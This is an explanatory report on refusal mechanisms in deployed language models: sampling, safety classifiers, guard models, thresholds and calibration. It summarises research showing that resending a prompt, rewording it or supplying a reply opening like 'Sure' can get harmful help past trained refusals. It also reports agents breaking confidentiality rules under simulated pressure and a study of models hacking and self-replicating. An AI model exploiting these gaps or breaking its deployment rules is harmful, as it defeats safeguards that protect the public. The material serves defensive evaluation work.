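# Separating refusal decisions from text generation in deployed language models

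## How a deployed model refuses, and where the decision can be made

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI turn these models into chat assistants through further training, part of which teaches the model to refuse requests for harmful help. With this method, called trained refusal, the model writes a refusal the same way it writes an answer. Because a partly random procedure picks the words, the model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Providers therefore place other checks around the model. Some are safety classifiers, programs that read a request or a reply and give it a harm score or label that the system acts on. Others are written rules about what the system may do, which ordinary software enforces.

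### Sampling and temperature

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply ends. Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities is called sampling, and the temperature setting controls how random the pick is. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, the software picks it at temperature T with a probability proportional to p^(1/T).

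Suppose a model has just read a harmful request and only three tokens could open its reply. "Sorry" leads into a refusal, while "Sure" and "Here" lead into an answer. With invented probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% at temperature 1, the formula gives:

| First token | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 100% | 99.2% | 90% | 69.1% |
| "Sure" | 0% | 0.8% | 8% | 20.6% |
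| "Here" | 0% | under 0.1% | 2% | 10.3% |

At temperature 1, a tenth of the replies start as answers, and at temperature 2 almost a third do. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Developers can also remove unlikely tokens before sampling. A "top-p" setting of 0.95 keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95%. In the example, at temperature 1, that would remove "Here" but keep "Sure".

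Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, 100 harmful requests from a public test set. Under greedy decoding, the model refused 91 of them, and 87 of those refusals began with the same words, "I'm sorry, but I". The probability of each later token depends on the words before it, so after this opening a continuation such as "can't help with that" is very likely. The first few tokens therefore largely determine whether the model refuses, though some replies start as if to comply and decline later.

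A model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally, also predict refusal before the first word of the reply. Howard and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations at the last token of the prompt. It predicted whether the greedy reply would be a refusal with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996 on all seven open models in the study. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one.) So the leaning toward refusal is largely in place once the model has processed the prompt, although a sampled reply can still go the other way.

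Developers cannot always choose greedy decoding as a remedy. For one Anthropic model on Amazon's cloud service, they must set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset, according to AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise has them omit temperature for the newer model.

In practice, greedy decoding does not always give the same reply to the same prompt either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, attributes this to rounding and changing batch sizes. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same prompt can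 therefore produce slightly different probabilities on a busy server and on a quiet one. If two tokens are nearly tied for most likely, this difference can change which one is chosen, and the replies diverge from there. Software can prevent this by adding numbers in the same order at every batch size, but Thinking Machines found that nearly all services did not do this.

Providers don't promise that a model will repeat its output exactly. According to *Content generation parameters*, Google Cloud lets developers set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but makes only a best effort to reproduce the same output. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) found that a model could refuse or answer the same harmful prompt depending on the seed and temperature, and that some variation remained even under greedy decoding.

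### One request through a deployed system

When a programmer asks a coding assistant built on Claude Fable 5.2 to find and fix the security flaws in a project, the system first assembles the full input, which consists of the programmer's request, earlier turns of the conversation, and any files, stored memories or search results the assistant has loaded. From here on, "prompt" means this full input.

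A classifier can check the prompt before the model starts writing. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company's classifiers run on every request and cover everything the model reads, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. If a classifier flags the request at this stage, the model writes nothing, and the developer's program receives a normal response, without an error code, whose stop reason is "refusal". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an extra field that can name the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology. Checking the prompt first can delay the response. When Howard and colleagues ran LlamaGuard-4, a guard model (a separate model that judges whether a prompt or response is harmful), on each prompt before the main model could start, the median wait for prompts that the main model did not refuse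 rose by 4.5% to 18.7%, depending on the main model.

If the request passes, the model writes its reply, and its training may lead it to refuse at this stage. The programmer may get the fixes, a polite refusal, or help with part of the task. From outside, the model's own refusal can be hard to tell apart from a classifier's block. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, both can reach the developer with the same stop reason, and the category field identifies a classifier. Counting refusals without reading that field therefore combines two different mechanisms.

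Another classifier can check the reply while the model writes it. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, its streaming service, which sends text to the user as the model produces it, has used such classifiers since the Claude 4 models. A classifier can stop the reply partway, and Anthropic tells developers to discard whatever has already arrived. A provider can also check the complete reply before sending any of it. The user then sees no part of a blocked reply, but has to wait for the whole text.

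To fix the flaws, the assistant also has to open files, edit them and perhaps run a test. The model does this through tool calls, short structured messages that name an action for other software to carry out. Before that software acts, a fixed policy check can compare the call with a written rule, such as one that allows edits inside the project folder and denies everything outside it. The check needs only the name of the action and its target, not an estimate of how harmful the conversation is. The result of the action is then added to the input for the model's next step, and the same series of checks can start over.

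These layers can be separated. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, use the same underlying model, and that Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards for general use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that Mythos 5, which went to a small group of trusted organizations, lacks the safety classifiers that can decline requests on Fable 5. A provider can thus add, retrain or remove a classifier without changing the model, whereas changing trained refusal means changing the model itself. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse after replies have been sent, which can inform later safeguards but cannot stop those replies.

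### Counting the errors

Most classifiers produce a score, and the provider picks a threshold, the score at or above which the output counts as a flag. Any threshold lets through some harmful requests and catches some harmless ones. Imagine 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
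| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 90 of 288, or 31%. The flag rate is the share of all requests that the classifier flags, here 2.9%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags, here 2%. Even at that rate, more than two thirds of flagged requests are harmless, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1.

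Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless requests but misses more harmful ones. If a higher threshold flagged 70 of 100 harmful requests and 30 harmless ones, precision would rise to 70% and recall would fall to 70%. The choice of threshold depends on how much harm a missed request could cause. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic strongly favored recall and deliberately blocked a range of requests it considered probably benign, which it calls a safety margin.

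The same terms apply to trained refusal if "flagged" is replaced with "refused". However, a prompt that the model refuses in nine runs out of ten has no fixed place in the table, because it belongs in the left column on some runs and the right column on others.

### What "deterministic" can mean

People often call separate checks "deterministic" to contrast them with sampled refusals. The word covers several properties, and a system can have one without the others.

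A check has a *repeatable score* if it always gives the same input the same number. A classifier that computes a score directly, with no random draw, has this property except for the rounding effects described above, which matter only for scores very close to the threshold. A model that writes its verdict as sampled text may give the same input different verdicts. Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku, at its default temperature of 1.0, to label other models' replies. When a model had given exactly the same reply to a prompt five times, Haiku still labeled those replies inconsistently in 1 of 643 cases for one model and 9 of 154 for another.

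A system has a *constant outcome* if the same prompt always ends the same way for the user. A repeatable classifier somewhere in the chain does not guarantee this, because the outcome depends on every step, including the model's sampled reply.

Finally, a check can apply an *inspectable rule*, a written rule that people can read and debate. The folder rule for the coding assistant is an example. A neural classifier generally isn't, even if it always gives the same input the same score, because what it has learned is stored in a large set of numerical weights. Even if its threshold is public, the reasons for a particular score can remain unclear.

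A decision can have all of these properties and still be wrong. A filter that blocks every prompt containing the word "kill" has a repeatable score, an inspectable rule and a constant outcome for each such prompt, but it also blocks a beginner who asks how to kill a frozen program. Howard and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, which restores a model's greedy refusals when the temperature is high. The method preserves mistaken refusals of harmless prompts along with justified ones, and it adds no protection where the greedy reply is harmful.

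### Checking prompts and checking responses

Whether a check can give a constant result for a given prompt depends on what it reads. Let p be the prompt and Y the reply the model samples. A check on the prompt computes a fixed function f(p), so it gives the same result every time it reads p. A check on the response computes g(Y), or g(p, Y) if it is an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with its prompt. Even if g is fixed, its result can still vary because Y varies. The result of a fixed rule on tool calls can also vary, because the model samples the calls that the software checks.

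Suppose that for some harmful prompt, 90 of every 100 sampled replies are refusals and 10 contain real help, and that a response classifier catches 9 of those 10. A user who sends the prompt once has a 90% chance of getting a trained refusal, a 9% chance of being blocked and a 1% chance of getting a harmful reply. If the draws are independent, a user who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), even though the classifier always gives the same score to the same text.

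A prompt check either blocks this prompt all 100 times or misses it all 100 times. If it misses, the outcome depends on the later layers, whose results can vary between attempts. A check that wrongly flags a harmless prompt is just as consistent, so resending the prompt unchanged doesn't help the user. Responses are still worth checking because a prompt may give little hint of what the model will produce.

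Howard and colleagues propose a method that lets a provider make some refusal decisions before sampling a reply. The software first decodes the start of a greedy reply and compares it with a list of known refusal openings. If the reply keeps matching, the system completes it and returns that refusal. Otherwise it discards the trial text and samples a new reply from the original prompt. The model generates the trial text without any random draws, so the routing decision depends only on p. Prompts that pass this check still get ordinary sampled replies, so their outcomes still vary.

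A user can type the same sentence twice and still give the prompt check two different inputs. From the second turn of a conversation onward, the prompt contains the model's earlier replies, which were sampled and so can vary. If the assistant searches the web before it answers, the prompt may also contain different pages on different days.

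## Refusals that depend on sampling

Larsen measured how often four open models refuse a prompt on one run and answer the same prompt on the next. The models have 7 to 12 billion parameters: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and Google's Gemma 3 12B. The prompts were 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, worded plainly with no tricks to get past the models' training. Each model replied to every prompt at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) with five random seeds at each, giving 20 replies per prompt for each model and 70,080 in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labeled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

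### How often the outcome changes

Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a prompt's 20 replies that have the most common label. It measures consistency, not safety, so a prompt with 20 refusals and a prompt with 20 compliant answers both score 1. One request for copyrighted content got 11 partial answers, 7 compliant ones and 2 refusals, so it scored 11/20, or 0.55. A prompt counts as unstable if it scores below 0.8, and as a flip if its replies don't all have the same label.

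| Model | Flips, all 20 replies | Unstable prompts | Flips at temperature 0 (5 replies) | Flips at temperature 1.0 (5 replies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Higher temperatures produced more flips but not more harmful help. The lowest compliance rate, 3.0%, came at temperature 1.0. Larsen suggests that replies at this setting are less coherent and often fail to engage with the request. Raising the temperature makes less probable replies more common, so it can produce more answers when a refusal is the most probable reply and more refusals when an answer is. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get a system to produce what its safeguards should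 block. Raising the model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed the measured success rate by up to 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction.

Instability was highest for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Of 112 such prompts, 100 were unstable, their mean index was 0.568, and 45.9% of the replies complied. For other topics, 22% of hacking prompts, 20% of misinformation prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable. Larsen suggests that safety training gives models clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether copying protected text is harmful at all. These figures are rough because the study assigned topics afterwards by keyword matching, and the unstable prompts in copyright, hacking and misinformation total 132, more than it reports for any single model across all topics. Still, much of the reported instability seems to involve copying, where a wrong answer does much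 less damage than, for example, instructions for a weapon.

### How much of the variation matters

Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts flipped, and many of these flips were between a refusal and partial help. If partial help counts as refusal, the figure drops to 11.4%, because the other 13.5% of prompts got a mixture of refusals and partial help but never a fully compliant answer. If it counts as compliance instead, the figure is 17.8%.

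The labels are uncertain too. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the replies of two of the models, and its labels matched those of Claude 3.5 Haiku on 89.1% of them. Refusals are so common that two judges labeling at random, in the same proportions, would agree about 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here it is (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62. The disagreements included 940 replies that Llama labeled as refusals and Haiku as full compliance. When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judge error explains only part of that drop, because discarding borderline replies also discards some real variation.

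Some flips come from the judge alone. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 flipped on 81 prompts, and at least 9 of those flips occurred because Haiku labeled identical replies differently. Monteuuis and colleagues found that the judge's temperature can matter more than the model's. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 changed the measured success of jailbreaks by 15 to 54 points, though on a small set of prompts.

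That leaves about one prompt in nine that got full compliance on some runs but not others, though this count still includes some judge noise. This variation makes single tests unreliable. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of one randomly chosen reply matched the majority label of all 20 replies for 92.5% of prompts.

### What repeated tries add up to

Let p now be the chance that a single reply to some prompt is harmful. The chance that the reply is safe is then 1 − p, and the chance that n independent replies are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one is harmful is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

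| Chance per try (p) | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula fits a user who starts a new conversation for each try, because within one conversation the growing prompt changes p.

The same arithmetic magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe replies as harmful, 100 tries will produce at least one false alarm for 63% of prompts, even if the model never fails. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* when they sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, 100 times each without changing a word. A crude check, which counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, found at least one success for all 50 requests, but some of the replies it counted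 were incoherent. When a language model rated how specific and convincing each answer was, 25 requests had at least one success. An informal reading of the replies put the figure at about 42%, or 21 requests.

Neither of these automated checks had found any successes with one try per request. If every request had the same p, a 50% success rate after 100 tries would imply a p of about 0.7%. A test with one try for each of 50 requests would then have a 70% chance of finding no successes.

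### Two systems with the same average

An average compliance rate doesn't determine how many harmful prompts a user can get answered by retrying. For example, systems A and B might each comply in 1% of replies to the same 100 harmful prompts. System A has a 1% chance of complying with any of the prompts on each try, while system B always complies with one prompt and never with the other 99.

| Share of prompts with at least one harmful reply | 1 try each | 10 tries each | 100 tries each |
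|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| System B | 1% | 1% | 1% |

After 100 tries per prompt, both systems have produced about 100 harmful replies. System A's are spread over about 63 prompts, while system B's all come from one. A test with one try per prompt cannot distinguish the systems. The developer of system B can find the bad prompt by testing and train the model to refuse it. In system A no prompt stands out, and a user who keeps resending the prompts can get an answer to most of them.

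Real systems fall between the two. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model how p varies across prompts with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. They derive that when the number of tries N is large, the share of prompts that have never had a harmful reply is roughly proportional to N^(−α). If many prompts have a p close to zero, α is small and extra tries reduce this share slowly. Ten times as many tries cut the share by a factor of about 2.5 when α = 0.4, and by a factor of 10 when α = 1.

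Feng and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks against two models. From 100 tries per prompt, they predicted the share of prompts that would fail within 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each prompt's observed failure rate into the retry formula, had an average error of 12.04 points. It treats a prompt with no failures in 100 tries as one that can never fail.

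Larsen's data somewhat favor system B. A fully compliant reply appeared for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, and for those a user would need a median of only two tries to get one. For the remaining 87%, none of the 20 replies fully complied.

### Repeated tries on larger models

The closest evidence for the leading models of 2026 concerns agents that use tools. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated workplaces with rules such as who may receive a confidential file. In the attack runs, a second model often played a user who tried to get the agent to break a rule, and conversations averaged 14.7 turns. The study ran each combination of scenario and attack ten times and counted the combinations in which the agent broke the rule at least once. The last column below applies the retry formula as if every combination carried the same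 risk.

| Model | Failed in 1 run | Failed at least once in 10 runs | Expected in 10 runs if risk were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 11% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 18% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 51% | 93% |

OpenAI's newer models did much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which failed in 48% of combinations in one run. Newer models from other companies did not always do better, and Mistral Large 3 had the worst result, at 59%. Repeating the runs exposed more failures in every model. The increase was well below what we would expect if every combination were equally likely to fail, so the failures cluster in certain combinations. The figures do not isolate the effect of sampling in the agent, because the simulated user adapts to what the agent writes, and the agent therefore receives different prompts in different runs.

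Rewording shows a similar pattern. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), GPT-4o refused 95.6% of 1,625 reworded prompts (25 variants of each of 65 originals). For 18 of the originals (27.7%), at least one variant got partial or full help. If every variant had been equally likely to get help, about two thirds of the originals would have had at least one variant that did.

Recent models can also refuse in some runs of an experiment but not in others. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4 of 40. The prompts may have differed between runs, so these totals do not isolate the effect of sampling. To match Larsen's study directly, researchers would need to send frontier models the identical prompt many times.

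### What greedy decoding leaves unsolved

In Larsen's data, setting the temperature to 0 reduced flips but did not eliminate them. The average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.0. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that greedy decoding creates an illusion of safety.

Their argument starts from the fact that a model gives some probability to a great many replies, of which greedy decoding reveals one. Suppose that the greedy reply to a prompt is a refusal, but that 1% of sampled replies would be harmful. A greedy test records no risk for this prompt. If the service then samples its replies, a user who tries 16 times has a 15% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. Joshi and colleagues call this concealed risk, and they claim that more capable models conceal a larger share of it. Their table compares one greedy reply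 per attack prompt with eight sampled replies, and includes these models:

| Model | Greedy reply harmful | At least one of 8 sampled replies harmful | Difference | Share of the eight-reply risk that is concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% | 26 points | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 points | 89% |

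The reasoning about a single prompt is correct, but the table only weakly supports the wider claim because sampling had eight chances to fail and greedy decoding had one. A fair test of the decoding method would compare one greedy reply with one sampled reply. Joshi and colleagues report success rates near zero for many models when they sample only once, so much of the difference may come from the number of tries.

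The concealed risk also does not grow among the stronger models. The difference stays at about 25 points from Mistral 7B to DeepSeek-R1-Distill. The concealed share rises because greedy failures become rarer, and the total risk with eight replies falls as well. It is also unclear to what extent the numbers were measured rather than simulated, because the surrounding text describes tests on attack prompts but the table's caption refers to "our simulations".

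The argument applies most clearly to a company that tests a model with greedy decoding and then lets users sample. If the company serves greedy replies too, users never see the harmful replies that sampling would have produced, and resending the same prompt gains them little. But greedy decoding only makes the outcome more consistent. It doesn't raise the probability the model assigns to refusing. If the greedy reply to a prompt is harmful, almost everyone who sends that prompt gets harmful help. Users can also reword a refused request and get a new greedy reply, which may be harmful.

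Setting the temperature to 0 does not make the outcome fully steady either, because of the rounding and batch-size effects described earlier. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies for 73.4% of Larsen's prompts at this setting, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. Most of the differences were harmless changes of wording, since just 9.2% of Qwen 2.5's prompts changed label. For Llama 3.1 8B, one greedy reply matched the majority label of five greedy replies 98.7% of the time. That figure measures how repeatable greedy replies are, so a developer cannot use it to estimate what the model would produce at another temperature.

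### Why the first tokens weigh so heavily

Sampling mattered more because models that started to answer a harmful request did not usually stop and refuse, a weakness known in 2024. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that safety training had changed mainly the first few tokens of replies from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2 models. Training made openings such as "I cannot" much more probable, but it had less effect on what the model wrote after a different opening. If sampling happened to produce "Sure", or an attacker supplied the first words, the model tended to continue with the answer.

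A made-up example shows how much recovery matters under repeated sampling. Suppose that 10% of the replies to a harmful prompt begin as answers. If the model then switches to a refusal in half of those cases, 5% of all replies are harmful, and the probability of at least one harmful reply in 100 tries is 99.4%. If it switches in 99% of those cases, with the first token just as random, 0.1% of all replies are harmful, and the probability falls to 9.5%.

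Researchers have since tried to extend the effect of training further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. It measures how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 rejected replies, up to position 128. The staged method produced about three times as much total suppression. Between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of earlier methods had typically faded, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with the standard one. The staged models were also better at resisting attacks that supply the start of the reply. These results don't give a value for p, because a model that is less likely to write those 200 replies could still sample other harmful ones.

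Another method checks the model's activations partway through a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into an unfinished reply. The activations at this marker distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones far more clearly than those at the reply's own tokens, and the distinction becomes clearer as the reply gets longer. A simple classifier can use these activations to detect a harmful reply even after the model has begun to comply, so a bad first token doesn't have to determine the outcome.

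## How a guard model turns a score into a decision

A guard model that samples its verdict can give different verdicts on the same input, just as a chat model can refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. Whether this happens depends on the guard's design. Some guards compute a score in a single pass, some write a short verdict, and some reason in writing about a policy before giving a verdict.

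### From text to verdict

HarmAug-Guard is an open classifier with 435 million parameters, trained to imitate a much larger safety model. It takes a prompt, or a prompt together with a reply. The network processes the whole text at once, and its last layer, called a classification head, outputs two logits, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe", which can take any value. The softmax function converts them into probabilities: if the logits are s and u, the probability of "unsafe" is eᵘ / (eˢ + eᵘ). With s = 0.5 and u = 1.9, that comes to 0.80. Mozilla.ai's guardrail software by default flags any text whose probability of "unsafe" is 0.5 or more, according to the *HarmAug-Guard* page in its documentation, and no step from text to decision involves a random draw.

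Llama Guard 3, from Meta, is a language model that generates its verdict as text. According to another Mozilla.ai page, *Llama Guard*, the software inserts the prompt, and optionally the reply, into a template that lists 14 categories of harm. The model then outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, classifies at once whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal and whether the reply is harmful.

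Guards of this type generate tokens by sampling unless the developer sets the temperature to 0. Ordinary software then has to interpret their output. According to *WildGuard*, Mozilla.ai's software blocks the text if WildGuard's output lacks a verdict on the request. With Llama Guard, the same software blocks the text only if the output contains the word "unsafe", so it lets the text through when the output is garbled.

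A provider can remove the sampling by reading the probabilities of the possible verdicts instead of the verdict the model writes. Suppose the next token is "unsafe" with probability 0.72, "safe" with probability 0.18 and something else with probability 0.10. At temperature 1, the guard would write "safe" in 18% of runs. The software can instead compute 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8 and use that as the score. Greedy decoding would also be repeatable here, but it returns only the word "unsafe", which in effect fixes the threshold at 0.5 and prevents the provider from adjusting it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a family of open guard models from the company Astroware AI that use the probability of the label they generate as their confidence.

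OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes, adds a reasoning step. The developer supplies a written policy along with the text to classify. The model first writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict in the format the policy specifies, such as a single 0 or 1, or a short record with the violated rule and a rationale. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends policies of about 400 to 600 tokens, with definitions and a few borderline examples. The model can check several policies at once, but each additional policy slightly lowers its accuracy.

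Reading the verdict token's probability does not remove the sampling from this design, because the reasoning that comes before the verdict is itself sampled text. If x is the input and r is one possible piece of reasoning, the overall probability of an "unsafe" verdict is

P(unsafe | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(unsafe | x, r),

summed over every possible r. One run reveals only the last factor, for one r. Suppose that 70% of the reasoning texts the model might write conclude that a prompt is harmful, and the other 30% conclude that it is safe. The verdict token's probability will then be near 100% in most runs and near 0% in the rest, and no single run will show that the case is close. The model can also state its confidence as "high" in the verdict, but that is more generated text.

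A provider could use greedy decoding throughout, or run the guard several times and count the verdicts. Repeated runs multiply the computing needed for a method that already uses a lot of it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company has devoted up to 16% of all computing in some launches to safety reasoning with an internal version of this guard.

### Setting the threshold

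To choose a threshold, a developer runs the guard on a calibration set, a collection of labeled prompts left out of the guard's training data. The example below has ten prompts with invented scores.

| Prompt | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write an email that tricks people into sending me their bank passwords | Harmful | 0.97 |
| Find out where this woman lives so I can scare her | Harmful | 0.91 |
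| Write a scene for my novel in which a thief steals a car | Harmless | 0.83 |
| Help me read my ex's messages without her knowing | Harmful | 0.74 |
| Write 50 reviews from customers who don't exist | Harmful | 0.58 |
| How do I kill a frozen program? | Harmless | 0.41 |
| Make this false rumor about my coworker more believable | Harmful | 0.32 |
| How can I recognize a scam email? | Harmless | 0.15 |
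| Who invented the padlock? | Harmless | 0.06 |
| Suggest a name for my cat | Harmless | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags the top five prompts. With a threshold of 0.3, it flags the top seven.

| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 71% | 40% |

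The lower threshold catches the rumor but also blocks the question about the frozen program. No threshold completely separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, because the scene for the novel scores higher than three of the harmful prompts. Separating them would require a better classifier.

Real calibration sets are much larger, and developers often start from a limit on one kind of error. If a developer wants to flag at most 1% of harmless prompts and has 1,000 of them, the developer would set the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. With only ten flagged prompts, the true false positive rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. The developer should also measure the final error rates on fresh prompts, because a threshold tuned to one set tends to perform better on that set than on others.

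One guard can have several thresholds. HaloGuard 1.0 has 75 labels, each combining a verdict with a policy area, and its developers set a separate threshold for each label. A provider can then accept more false positives for weapons, for example, than for legal advice. The drawback is that each threshold is based on fewer examples.

Long texts need different thresholds too. HaloGuard 1.0 can split a long document into overlapping windows, classify each one and flag the document if it flags any window. A text of 10,000 tokens takes about four windows of 4,096 tokens. If each window had an independent 4.3% chance of a false positive, the document would have a 16% chance. Overlapping windows often get the same result, so the real figure would be lower, but a threshold chosen on short prompts will still flag too many long documents.

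### Calibration, and why 0.5 is arbitrary

A guard's scores are calibrated if they match how often prompts with those scores are harmful. For example, about 80% of prompts that score about 0.8 should be harmful. Softmax makes the outputs for each prompt lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but it does not guarantee calibration.

A guard can be badly calibrated and still rank prompts well. Squaring every score in the table above changes what the scores mean but not their order, so a threshold of 0.25 flags exactly the prompts that 0.5 flagged before. A provider who picks the threshold from measured error rates therefore doesn't need calibrated scores. Calibration matters when someone copies a threshold from one guard to another, or treats a score as the probability of harm.

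Even with perfect calibration, 0.5 is the best threshold only if both kinds of error do equal damage. Let M be the damage from missing a harmful prompt and B the damage from blocking a harmless one. If a prompt is harmful with probability q, allowing it does qM damage on average and blocking it does (1 − q)B. Blocking does less damage when q is greater than B / (B + M). If a miss does nine times as much damage as a wrongful block, the provider should block every prompt with a probability above 0.1.

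Calibration also depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. In HaloGuard 1.0's training data, that share is 35%. If a guard were calibrated on that mix and then used in a service where 1% of prompts are harmful but the prompts are otherwise similar, a prompt that scored 0.5 would have less than a 2% chance of being harmful.

### Slightly different scores for the same text

A guard that makes no random draws can still give the same text slightly different scores because of the rounding and batch-size effects described earlier. These differences can build up in generated text. Thinking Machines sent one question to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave a person's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the replies diverged further after that.

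A classification head produces only one score, so a small rounding difference can't carry over into later tokens. It can change the decision only if the score is close to the threshold. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured this effect in a small language model's choice of next token. Changing the batch size from 1 to 32 altered the top choice in 62 of 32,640 cases (0.19%), and in all 62, the logits of the two leading tokens had been less than 0.05 apart. For a guard that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe", that gap corresponds to scores between about 48.8% and 51.2%.

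The scores can move further than this suggests. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and ran each under many server settings. At full numerical precision, changing the batch size changed no labels. In bf16, a less precise 16-bit format, it shifted up to 56.7 percentage points of probability between classes, though labels changed only where the leading classes were nearly tied. Counting changed labels can therefore miss score changes that matter to a provider. With two classes, the label changes at 0.5, but a provider with a threshold of 0.9 needs to know how much scores near 0.9 move.

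Kasa and colleagues also found an error that, unlike rounding, can change the label even when the score is far from the threshold. To process texts of different lengths together, software pads the shorter ones with blank tokens. In the classifiers based on GPT-2, an older model, the blanks came before the text and changed the position number of every real token, so the network received a different input. This changed the label in about one in five comparisons. Numbering only the real tokens removed the effect, and a Qwen3 model, which encodes positions differently, was not affected.

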